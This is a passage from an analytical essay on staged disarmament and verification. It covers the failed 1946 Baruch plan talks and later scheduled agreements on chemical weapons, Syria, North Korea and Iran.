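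Negotiators do not have to match every concession exactly, as long as they keep the difference small enough that both sides still have something to gain. With these figures, one side could give up as much as 37.5 before the other gave up anything, and the other would still gain by finishing.

Building trust in small steps is harder with weapons than with donations, because weapons affect the parties' bargaining power. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, given that war is costly and some settlement should usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that governments cannot always commit to keeping a settlement. Suppose a concession would make its recipient stronger. The recipient promises not to use its new strength to demand more, but nobody can enforce this promise. The other side foresees the demand, so it refuses the concession, or even attacks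 while it still has the advantage.

Robert Powell had earlier applied similar reasoning to arming. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) summarises his result that the cost of arms and the shift in power they bring can explain why states arm, or go to war to stop a rival from arming.

This can happen even if both sides are honest. A government may fully intend to keep its word, but its successors may be ahead of a weakened rival and have strong reasons to ask for more. The government's good record from the early steps is limited evidence of how it would behave then, because it built that record while the two sides were equal.

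Small steps help if the weaker side can stop before the balance has moved very far. They help less if the losses add up and the weaker side cannot rebuild what it has given up. So negotiators should try to balance how exposed each side is, which may mean matching different kinds of concessions. For instance, equal cuts in atomic weapons could not have addressed Bush's worry about the Soviet army. The British and French plan of 1954 at least put bombs and armies into the same exchange.

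### When safety comes only at the end

In the example, the rival gained a benefit of 16 as soon as each tenth of the missiles was gone. Nuclear weapons may not work that way. If a country dismantles 90 of its 100 bombs, the remaining ten could still destroy its rival's ten largest cities.

Suppose instead that the whole benefit of 160 arrives only when the last missile is gone. Each step then costs 10 and brings nothing until the tenth. An honest party loses 30 if its partner cheats at the third step and 100 if its partner cheats at the tenth. The second loss is the same as in the single exchange, so the steps spread out the sacrifice without reducing the final risk. If the honest party expects a dishonest partner to wait until the tenth step, it again needs 62.5 per cent confidence before starting.

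Disarmament is also hardest to verify near zero. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance less. If two rivals have a hundred bombs each, an extra one makes little difference, but a single hidden bomb could decide a crisis between countries that are supposed to have none. The reward for cheating is therefore biggest in the final steps, which may help explain why the nuclear powers have scrapped most of their warheads but are still far from agreeing to give up the rest.

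Negotiators can reduce the problem by giving the early steps some value of their own. The 1963 test ban reduced fallout, for example, and the NPT offered access to nuclear power. Such benefits cannot replace the safety that states hope for at the end, but they mean a state still gains something from the first steps if the later ones never happen.

### Steps that the other side can see

In the example, each party knows at once when the other has cheated, but parties to a real agreement need a way to find out. Schelling observed that a bargain may have to refer to something visible even when the parties care about something else. Employers pay salesmen for their sales because they cannot measure how hard the salesmen work. Likewise, a disarmament treaty can refer to the number of missiles in silos or the amount of uranium that leaves a mine, but not to peaceful intentions.

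Schelling also thought a threat should leave as little room for judgement as possible. If a treaty is vague about what counts as a violation, both sides may prefer to decide that none has occurred, because punishing one would hurt them both. The phrase "the necessary conditions of confidence" in the staged plan of 1956 was vague in this way. A threat to abandon a whole treaty over one late report is also hard to believe, and a government could exploit this by committing many small violations. Schelling proposed answering each small violation with a small penalty, which does little enough harm to the side imposing it to be carried out, and which shows that more penalties will follow.

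If seeing is so useful, rivals might simply let inspectors look at everything. Coe and Vaynman explain why they usually refuse. In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other might attack, build weapons of its own, or offer a deal. For a deal to hold, the state that might arm must have more to lose by cheating than to gain. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, their condition is

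[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If a weapon is quick to build or very powerful, τ has to be higher, so inspectors need to see more.

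This alone would not prevent agreement. With enough access, inspectors could bring τ close to certainty, and Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would then always be possible, however tempting cheating was. But inspectors who look for weapons also learn where a country's bases are, how well it defends them and what it lacks. The more they see, the better their own government would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would do better to use this information than to keep the deal. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other unsafe, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

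Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. The ships took years to build and were very hard to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British ministers also worried about what France would think of their promise to defend it. These concerns appear in private papers, which are better evidence of motive than a speech would be.

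Iraq is a more disturbing case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

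Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the war would have been avoided. That seems too confident, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended and Washington had been trying to remove him for years. They also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much of that spending better inspection would have prevented.

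Still, negotiators can change the trade-off by changing the inspections. In the early 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators discussed eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers satellites could easily miss. The United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged that they would see enough, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

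The change of leadership in Moscow may have mattered as much as the sensor. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political uncertainty, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and his Politburo concluded that the Soviet military was resisting inspection largely to hide its waste and incompetence.

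Inspection is hard to divide into steps. A state that stops disarming halfway keeps its remaining weapons, but it cannot take back what inspectors have learned. That information is also more dangerous while the other side still has the weapons to act on it, which is why Wallace objected to making the Soviet Union disclose its secrets first. A treaty could instead widen inspectors' access as the inspecting state disarmed, but that state would then have to give up its first weapons knowing less about its rival.

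Coe and Vaynman suggest giving the monitoring to a neutral body that would reveal only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a body, but the CIA reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

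## Whether a different sequence could have saved the 1946 talks

Wallace blamed the deadlock of 1946 largely on the order of steps in the American plan, and Moscow objected to it too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that *Pravda*, in its first detailed attack on the Baruch plan, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. If the order was the main obstacle, a better schedule might have produced a treaty. But if Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever Washington offered, or Washington would not have given up its bombs on any schedule, the order of steps was not the main disagreement.

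### What Stalin's files contain

The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained a set of cables from Stalin's personal files, now online in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Most date from the last three months of 1946, when Molotov was preparing for debates at the UN and Stalin was in Sochi, signing his cables "Druzhkov".

The cables are mainly about tactics. Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* asked to add inspection to answer American criticism, and did not argue that it would make anyone safer. In reply, Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* suggested adopting the American wording on control as an addendum, so that Moscow could call the whole thing a "Russian-American proposal". He also wanted Soviet speakers to stress that their country had never misused its veto. Later that month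 Stalin agreed that Soviet diplomats should not point out that control of other arms, unlike atomic control, would be temporary.

However, Stalin called for permanent atomic control in a private cable, which he had no need to do if he saw inspection only as a slogan. Still, he did not say what inspectors would be allowed to see.

In his commentary for the Wilson Center, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, writes that the cables show Stalin and Molotov took great care over their position, but not that either thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. He wanted to keep the United States from profiting politically from its monopoly in the meantime, so it made sense to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a coherent alternative.

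Gromyko was blunter when he looked back forty years later. He was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. The second remark leaves a little room for a different sequence to have worked. If Stalin refused partly because he expected Truman to refuse, a believable American promise might have mattered. But Gromyko was speaking after the bomb had helped make his country a superpower, and he may have found it hard to imagine Stalin choosing anything else.

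Foreign inspectors would have been a problem in any sequence. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Moscow had reason to fear them because they could locate mines and plants for an American attack, and their presence might weaken the regime at home. Skobel'tsyn, the adviser who had complained of "passive defense", expected any international control body to be "in reality, probably… American". Summerscales writes that Stalin's successors were also extremely resistant to intrusive inspections, and that the deadlock eased only as satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling let governments watch from a distance.

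### What Washington wanted

Truman was in no hurry to make concessions because by early 1946, despite Bush and Conant's estimates, he believed the American monopoly would last a long time. Zaidi and Dafoe trace this belief directly to Groves. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed that December that it already covered 97 per cent of output. Because the effort was secret, he could dismiss his critics as uninformed without revealing what they didn't know.

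He underestimated both Soviet uranium supplies and Soviet industry. Cost was also less of a barrier than it seemed. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the researcher Carl Shulman with calculating that the war-damaged Soviet economy's annual output was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

The American armed forces were coming to depend on the bomb. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the postwar arms talks Wu draws on, concluded that by January 1947 demobilisation had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the American plan "would leave the United States naked". He thought this might explain why the Americans never described the stages in detail. If he was right, Washington was pressing Moscow to accept a plan that it could no longer safely carry out quickly. According to the Department of Energy's history, American officials argued among themselves about the veto but never considered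 concessions on the Authority or the staged transition.

The United States kept producing atomic bombs throughout the talks. Wu thinks the Bikini test, held less than a month after the talks opened, may well have cast doubt on American pledges to disarm.

By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and others wanted to make sure the public blamed Moscow when the talks failed. Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer as saying that the plan had been "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement." Truman later called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", but the majority consisted largely of friendly governments, so the vote is weak evidence that the terms were fair to the Soviet Union.

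Even so, at least part of the effort was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the Acheson-Lilienthal report's writers believed their plan could work, and Truman was interested enough early in 1946 to let it go forward. His interest faded as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. Oppenheimer also changed his mind, and by mid-1947 he was asking Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks.

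### The quarrel over the veto

In public, Baruch and Gromyko argued less about stages than about Baruch's demand that no great power be able to veto punishment for violations. Baruch said the time between a violation and the response would be too short for debate. Gromyko replied in July that undermining the unanimity of the great powers would be wrong and perhaps fatal.

Acheson and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was fighting for something worthless. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down, and a vote in the Security Council would make little difference. Wallace similarly told Truman that once states had ratified the treaty, any violation would leave the others free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war.

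Wallace and the other critics of Baruch's demand to remove the veto were right that it would have made little practical difference. No UN vote could have made it safe to punish the Soviet Union or the United States, and a government that was ready to go to war would hardly have held back because it lost one. The law was less clear than Wallace suggested. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an "armed attack", and a government that had only seized an atomic plant would not yet have attacked anybody. But as Wu recounts, a memorandum from the American delegation had already suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations. Other states would then have had legal grounds to act, and Baruch could have left the veto alone.

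The United States would probably also have rejected Baruch's rule if somebody had tried to apply it to Americans. It had insisted on a veto when governments drafted the Charter, because Congress would not let other countries order American troops into action. In 1948 a Senate committee observed that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of force.

Baruch's demand on the veto gave Moscow an easy way to refuse. Bechhoefer thought it allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason", because Soviet delegates could defend the Charter, which small and large states had just signed, and say less about inspection. The Americans also missed a chance to move the debate on in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency should decide some matters by majority vote "in appropriate cases". They could have asked which cases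 it meant. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for the failure to explore the offer, but Baruch had left his post on 4 January, so his successors presumably share the blame. Baruch had also told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that compromise had become difficult.

The United States would have given up very little by dropping the demand. Doing so would have removed a Soviet excuse, but the two sides would still have had to agree on what to do with the bombs and what powers to give the inspectors.

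### Whose fault the failure was

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and the talks would probably have failed even without one of them. They doubt that better-informed and better-organised policymaking would have produced an agreement. For Soviet policy they rely heavily on Craig and Radchenko, who describe a Stalin fully committed to his bomb and untroubled by the prospect of an arms race. In their account, he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract knowledge from the Americans. Only very different circumstances might have helped. For example, one historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

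Other writers put more weight on American conduct. Barton Bernstein observed that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into keeping domestic atomic energy under civilian control than into analysing their government's plans for international control. The people best able to criticise the plan therefore criticised it too little. Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* suggests, more harshly, that Baruch designed his proposal as a propaganda ploy. Joseph Lieberman, in a 1970 book that Wu uses, argued that Washington might have won some concessions on inspectors by recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu notes that nobody can prove or disprove this.

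These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly answering different questions. One is whether the United States ever made an offer that a wary but honest Soviet government could have accepted, and the other is whether Stalin would have accepted such an offer. The answer to both is probably no, though the American terms were bad enough that the second was never tested.

Kydd's theory of costly signals helps to explain why Washington learned so little from the Soviet refusal. As with Acheson's test, a Soviet government that sincerely wanted to disarm had almost as much reason to refuse Baruch's terms as one that wanted a bomb. American officials took the refusal as proof of bad faith. The archives suggest that they were largely right about Stalin, but they could not have learned this from his answer to the plan. The United States did little that an untrustworthy government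 would have been reluctant to do, so the Soviet Union learned just as little about American intentions.

Any judgement about what else might have happened rests on a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to study how people formed beliefs and reacted instead of drawing lessons mainly from the final result. The Soviet record is also thin. Most of the published cables date from after October 1946, when the two sides had been deadlocked for months, and they show Stalin choosing his words for a debate. No cable shows him weighing a better American offer, because he never received one. Within these limits, we can still ask what three changes would have altered.

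### A treaty with fixed dates

If Baruch had taken Wallace's advice and named the year the United States would destroy its last bomb, he would have answered *Pravda*'s best question. But the two sides would have struggled to agree on the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that stages are especially hard to balance when the parties disagree about how much each one is worth. For example, both sides could sincerely have thought that a schedule ending the American arsenal in 1951 was a bad bargain. Groves, who expected the American monopoly to last until about 1965, would have thought that his country was sacrificing fourteen years of it. Soviet leaders, who by Lieberman's account knew that they could build a bomb in three or four years, would have expected the monopoly to be gone by 1950. They would have been opening their mines and abandoning their own bomb in return for the end of an American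 lead that was about to disappear anyway.

Fixed dates would not have made Moscow more willing to accept inspectors either. When it later moved towards inspection and a simultaneous start, the argument shifted to who should own the plants and what inspectors could look at. A fixed sequence in 1946 would probably have started that argument a year or two sooner. That would have been useful, because Stalin would have had to accept or refuse inspection under a treaty that also bound the Americans. Other governments would have learned much more from a refusal on those terms than they did from the Soviet abstention.

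### A halt to American production

In the summer of 1946 the United States could have stopped making bombs and postponed the tests at Bikini while the talks went on. At first it would have given up few bombs by doing so. It had about half a dozen in mid-1946 and still had fewer than twenty in 1947, so a pause of some months would have left it with perhaps a dozen fewer at most. Gromyko could no longer have complained that the stockpile was growing during the talks.

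A halt also comes closer to a costly signal than anything the Americans did. But Moscow would have wanted to confirm it rather than rely on another American promise, and for that the United States would have had to admit foreign inspectors to Oak Ridge and Hanford. The inspectors might have learned how few bombs there were, which American officials badly wanted to hide.

A long pause was the greater danger. In 1946 Stalin's engineers were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale, and an American halt would not have slowed them. The talks dragged on until 1949. If production had stayed frozen until then, the United States would have faced the first Soviet test with about as many bombs as it had in 1946, instead of the more than one hundred it had. A matching Soviet halt would have removed this risk, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could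 have checked it.

Even so, a pause limited to the second half of 1946 seems a reasonable gamble. It would have risked little and made the American position easier to defend to governments not already on Washington's side. It seems much less likely that it would have persuaded Stalin to stop.

### Going to Moscow before Hiroshima

Bohr wanted to begin earlier, before anybody had a bomb to give up. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. But Roosevelt often agreed with people in person and objected later, and he mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill hoped the bomb would keep the Soviet Union in check and assure British and American domination after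 the war.

Truman had another chance to discuss the bomb with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, but avoided telling him about it clearly. In September Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, proposed a direct agreement among the three wartime allies. The Soviet Union would refrain from developing atomic weapons, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. By then Stalin had begun his crash programme to build one. When Byrnes finally raised the subject in Moscow in December, he had already agreed on a position with Britain and Canada. One historian whom Wu cites thinks this looked to the Soviets like a conspiracy.

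Of the three changes, Bohr's would have altered the problem most. In 1944 there was no arsenal, so the governments would not have had to decide whether one of them should disarm before or after control was working. While they were still allies, they could have promised each other not to build bombs, or to build them only under joint supervision. Stalin had a project but had not yet committed his full resources to it. An early approach might have reached him before he decided he had to have the weapon.

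Bohr's memorandum gave no details of inspection, raw materials or what to do with existing plants, and Stalin disliked foreign inspectors at least as much in 1944 as in 1946. Roosevelt would not readily have slowed the American project for talks while the war with Germany continued. He might have got a polite answer from Moscow and then had the same quarrel over mines and factories, with less mistrust on both sides but also less time to settle it.

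Soviet spies had been reporting on the project since 1943, which weakens the usual objection to Bohr, that he would have given away the secret. Stalin already knew about the project, but hearing about it from Roosevelt would have shown him that his ally was willing to tell him.

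## What happened when disarmament followed a schedule: chemical weapons, North Korea and Iran

In 1946 Wallace asked for a treaty with a definite sequence of events. Governments have since signed several agreements of roughly that kind, and enough time has passed to see how well their schedules worked. For each agreement, it helps to ask who acted first, who decided when a step was complete, what either side could reverse, and where the schedule broke down.

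### Chemical weapons: ten years that became twenty-six

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. It immediately banned making, acquiring or using chemical weapons, and gave states that already had them ten years to destroy them, which is close to the arrangement Wallace wanted. The convention also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors.

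States had to disclose their chemical weapons before destroying them. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires each state to declare the coordinates of every storage site and the quantity of every chemical there. Inspectors check the declaration promptly, and nothing may leave the site except to be destroyed.

Destruction then followed dates and percentages. The strictest schedule covered "Category 1", the most dangerous weapons, such as those filled with sarin, VX or mustard gas. Russia, which had the largest stock, missed every original date:

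| Share of Category 1 destroyed | Treaty date | Russia's revised date | When Russia got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | April 2002, then left open | April 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | April 2007 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | December 2009 | November 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | April 2012 | September 2017 |

The first step was tiny because the negotiators wanted to build confidence early and let states learn how to do the work. Cutting by equal percentages would keep Russia's stock about 1.4 times the size of America's at each stage if both met the deadlines. A similar rule for missiles had been a serious obstacle in 1962, but a few thousand extra tonnes of gas gave Russia little advantage over a country with nuclear weapons.

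By the first deadline, the United States had destroyed more than 15 per cent of its Category 1 weapons and Russia had destroyed none, mainly because it was short of money, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Miss CWC Deadline*. If each side's next step had depended on the other completing its last one, the programme might have ended then. But the United States continued, and *Deadlines Extended for Russian Chemical Demilitarization* (Boyd, 2002) reports that it and India met the 20 per cent deadline.

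Inspectors watched the destruction, and the conference of all the member states granted generous extensions, so neither Washington nor Moscow decided whether a step was complete. The OPCW's *Extension of the Intermediate and Final Deadlines* (2003) gave Russia a new date for destroying 20 per cent of its stockpile, but specified only that the 45 per cent deadline would come after that. Specific dates followed three years later in the OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date* (2006), which also acknowledged substantial foreign aid. The United States, Russia's former enemy, was among the governments helping to pay for the destruction.

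The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed no extension beyond April 2012, and the two big possessors, the United States and Russia, both missed that date. At the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its Category 1 stock and Russia 60 per cent, according to the OPCW. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, quotes a citizens' representative in Kentucky who said the main difficulty was persuading the military to neutralise the chemicals instead of incinerating them. Even Albania, with only sixteen tonnes, finished a few months late, reportedly because its incinerator burned out.

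Members of the OPCW expected some states to miss the 2012 deadline. In *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), they told late states to finish "in the shortest time possible", name their own completion dates, report regularly and invite visitors to their destruction plants. The decision contained no penalties and did not declare any state in violation. Iran objected, wanting the members to recognise non-compliance and report it to the United Nations. The American lawyer David Koplow took a similar view of the law in *Train Wreck*, calling the delay a blatant breach of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions.

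Iran and Koplow were probably right about the law, but the softer response worked. The OPCW (2017) announced on 27 September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 tonnes it had declared. The United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, bringing the total for all countries to more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the OPCW (2023). Rozei attributes the American timetable to two five-year extensions, but the treaty permitted only one, and the United States finished eleven years late.

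The Convention could withstand these delays because little depended on meeting the schedule. Both late states had nuclear weapons, their generals had little use for ageing chemical weapons, and states that had finished early were in no great danger from those that had not. Destruction was also irreversible by definition, so a late state could stop but could not easily undo its progress.

The schedule applied only to weapons that states had declared, so a small secret stock would not show up in any of the percentages. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW congratulated Russia, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

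### Syria in nine months

Syria went through the same process quickly. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and in September President Bashar al-Assad agreed, under American and Russian pressure, to join the Convention and give up his chemical weapons. The Security Council and the OPCW set a deadline of mid-2014 for eliminating the whole programme.

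Syria moved first, while the United States only held off bombing, a concession it could withdraw within hours. OPCW inspectors confirmed what left the declared sites. Ships then took the chemicals out of the country, which made the step very hard to reverse. The last consignment sailed in June 2014. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria had declared about 1,300 tonnes, which an international operation destroyed.

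Syria's declaration was the weak point, because from 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that it was complete. Investigators also found that Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors did not get to the places they most wanted to see until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several locations that were not among the 26 Assad's government had listed in 2013, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new government added a production plant and two storage sites to the declaration in June, and destroyed 42 of the bombs under OPCW supervision in August. In early November inspectors found what was probably more equipment, the Syrian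 state news agency SANA reported. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

This is the problem of hidden weapons that McCloy and Zorin could not settle in 1961. The nine-month schedule removed most of the danger, but inspectors still lacked the access they needed to deal with the rest. A slower schedule would probably not have helped, since inspectors spent another ten years asking questions and still needed a change of government to get answers. It would also have left 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in the middle of a civil war, where any of several armies might have captured them.

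### North Korea: a quick freeze and slow reactors

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, began with a freeze. North Korea would shut down its reactor and plutonium-separation plant at Yongbyon and let IAEA inspectors monitor them. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. In the meantime, it would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Both governments promised to move towards normal relations.

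The later steps depended on construction of the new reactors. Inspectors could not investigate how much plutonium North Korea had already made until "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, and a later contract had to define that phrase. North Korea would finish dismantling its own plants when the new reactors were complete.

North Korea acted first, within weeks, but could easily reverse its steps. Its plants stayed intact, and some 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed in storage at Yongbyon. The United States could also back out by ending oil shipments, though it could not recover oil that North Korea had already burned.

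The consortium poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, a few months before the target year for finishing them. In October an American envoy, James Kelly, accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. American officials said the North Koreans admitted it, but Pyongyang denied making any such admission. Oil shipments stopped in November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

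The United States said North Korea had cheated while taking the oil. North Korea said the United States had already failed to deliver the reactors on time or normalise relations, and that President George W. Bush had named it as part of an "axis of evil". Both were partly right. North Korea did have an enrichment programme, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. But the reactors were years late, Congress had never liked paying for the oil, and Bush's administration had doubted the agreement from the start.

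The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea separated the plutonium in the stored fuel rods, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. American officials were right that enrichment violated the bargain, but ending the freeze in response let North Korea return to plutonium, its quicker route to a bomb.

### "Action for action"

In September 2005 the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia agreed on a statement under which North Korea would abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes. All sides would proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action", but this did not specify who would act first. Within a day North Korea was insisting on a light-water reactor before it disarmed, while the United States would discuss one only afterwards. The US Treasury had also just moved against a bank in Macau that held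 about $25 million of North Korean money, and North Korea stayed away from the talks until after its first nuclear test.

The negotiators did better in 2007, when they replaced the slogan with a list of steps. North Korea shut Yongbyon and readmitted inspectors in exchange for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It then began disabling the plants in return for more oil and the promise of political concessions. In June 2008 it handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities and blew up a cooling tower in front of television cameras.

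The two sides then disagreed over how to check the declaration. The United States wanted agreed rules for verification, including the right to take samples, before it removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea replied that verification belonged to a later phase and stopped disabling the plants. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, believing it had a spoken understanding on sampling, but in December the North Koreans refused to commit to sampling in writing. They launched a rocket the following April, expelled the inspectors again after the Security Council condemned the launch, and tested a second bomb in May.

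A year and a half of small exchanges had gone reasonably well because each action was visible and required fairly little of either side. Sampling was a much bigger step, since it could reveal how much plutonium North Korea had and whether it had lied. The negotiators had put off the question of sampling without setting a deadline for settling it.

### Hanoi: a large deal and a partial one

President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, met in Singapore in June 2018 and endorsed "complete denuclearization" without saying how to achieve it. By their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea had perhaps a few dozen nuclear weapons and had tested missiles that might reach the American mainland.

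Kim offered a partial deal: he would permanently dismantle the plants at Yongbyon, with American experts present, if the Security Council lifted a large part of its sanctions. Trump proposed a much larger deal, in which North Korea would give up all its nuclear weapons, its bomb fuel and its other weapons programmes, and could then expect a prosperous future. The leaders left early without signing anything.

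Trump told reporters that the North Koreans "wanted the sanctions lifted in their entirety". That night their foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said they had asked for partial relief, from five of the eleven UN resolutions. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because those five resolutions, from 2016 and 2017, contained most of the measures that hurt North Korea's economy most, including bans on its exports of coal, textiles and seafood.

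For the United States, this meant giving up most of its bargaining power in exchange for only part of North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea also had finished weapons and at least one enrichment plant outside Yongbyon. The UN sanctions would have been hard to restore once lifted, because Russia or China could have vetoed their return. The American offer would have required Kim to give up everything that protected him before he knew whether the United States would keep its word.

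There was room for a smaller deal. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, who opposed a partial deal, later wrote that Trump asked Kim whether he might accept a percentage reduction in sanctions, and that Kim did not take up the idea. American officials said afterwards that nobody in the administration favoured a step-by-step approach. The summit is therefore poor evidence that either the large deal or the partial one was unworkable in itself. Trump and Kim had also arrived with very different demands, little preparation by their officials, and no agreement on what "denuclearization" included. Kim may never have intended to give up his last weapons.

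### Iran: from a pause to a dated plan

Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) began with an interim deal in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, began to dilute or convert its more highly enriched uranium, and let inspectors visit its main enrichment plants daily. The six powers released $4.2 billion of frozen oil money in eight instalments, two of which depended on progress with the dilution. They also eased some trade sanctions.

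The interim deal put the most worrying work on hold, so the negotiators could miss several deadlines without either side gaining much from the delay. This solved a problem Gromyko had complained about in 1946, that one side's position improved as the talks dragged on. Both sides could also go back to what they had been doing before. In July 2015 they agreed on the full plan, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

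Iran began the cuts required by the nuclear deal on Adoption Day, in October 2015. Over the next three months it removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that the work was complete, and the main nuclear sanctions were lifted the same day. On Transition Day, in October 2023, the United States would formally repeal sanctions that its president had until then only suspended. On Termination Day, in October 2025, the Security Council would end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Some limits on enrichment would end around then, and others fifteen years into the deal.

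Iran moved first, and an international body checked its work by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. This part went very well. But for eight years, the American side of the deal would depend on presidents choosing to renew the suspensions of sanctions. A president could end that relief with a signature, while Iran would have to install new centrifuges and enrich a new stockpile to get back what it had given up.

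The negotiators had also found a way round the veto, which had caused Baruch so much trouble. If a participant complained that Iran was in serious breach, the Security Council had thirty days to pass a resolution *continuing* sanctions relief. Without that resolution the old sanctions would return, so any permanent member could use its veto to bring them back.

Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He objected that the plan left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He also objected that the limits would expire, but the expiry dates had made the plan acceptable to Tehran. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then broke them a few at a time, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent. In talks on restoring the plan, Iran and the United States had the familiar quarrel over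 who should go first. Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which President Biden could not give.

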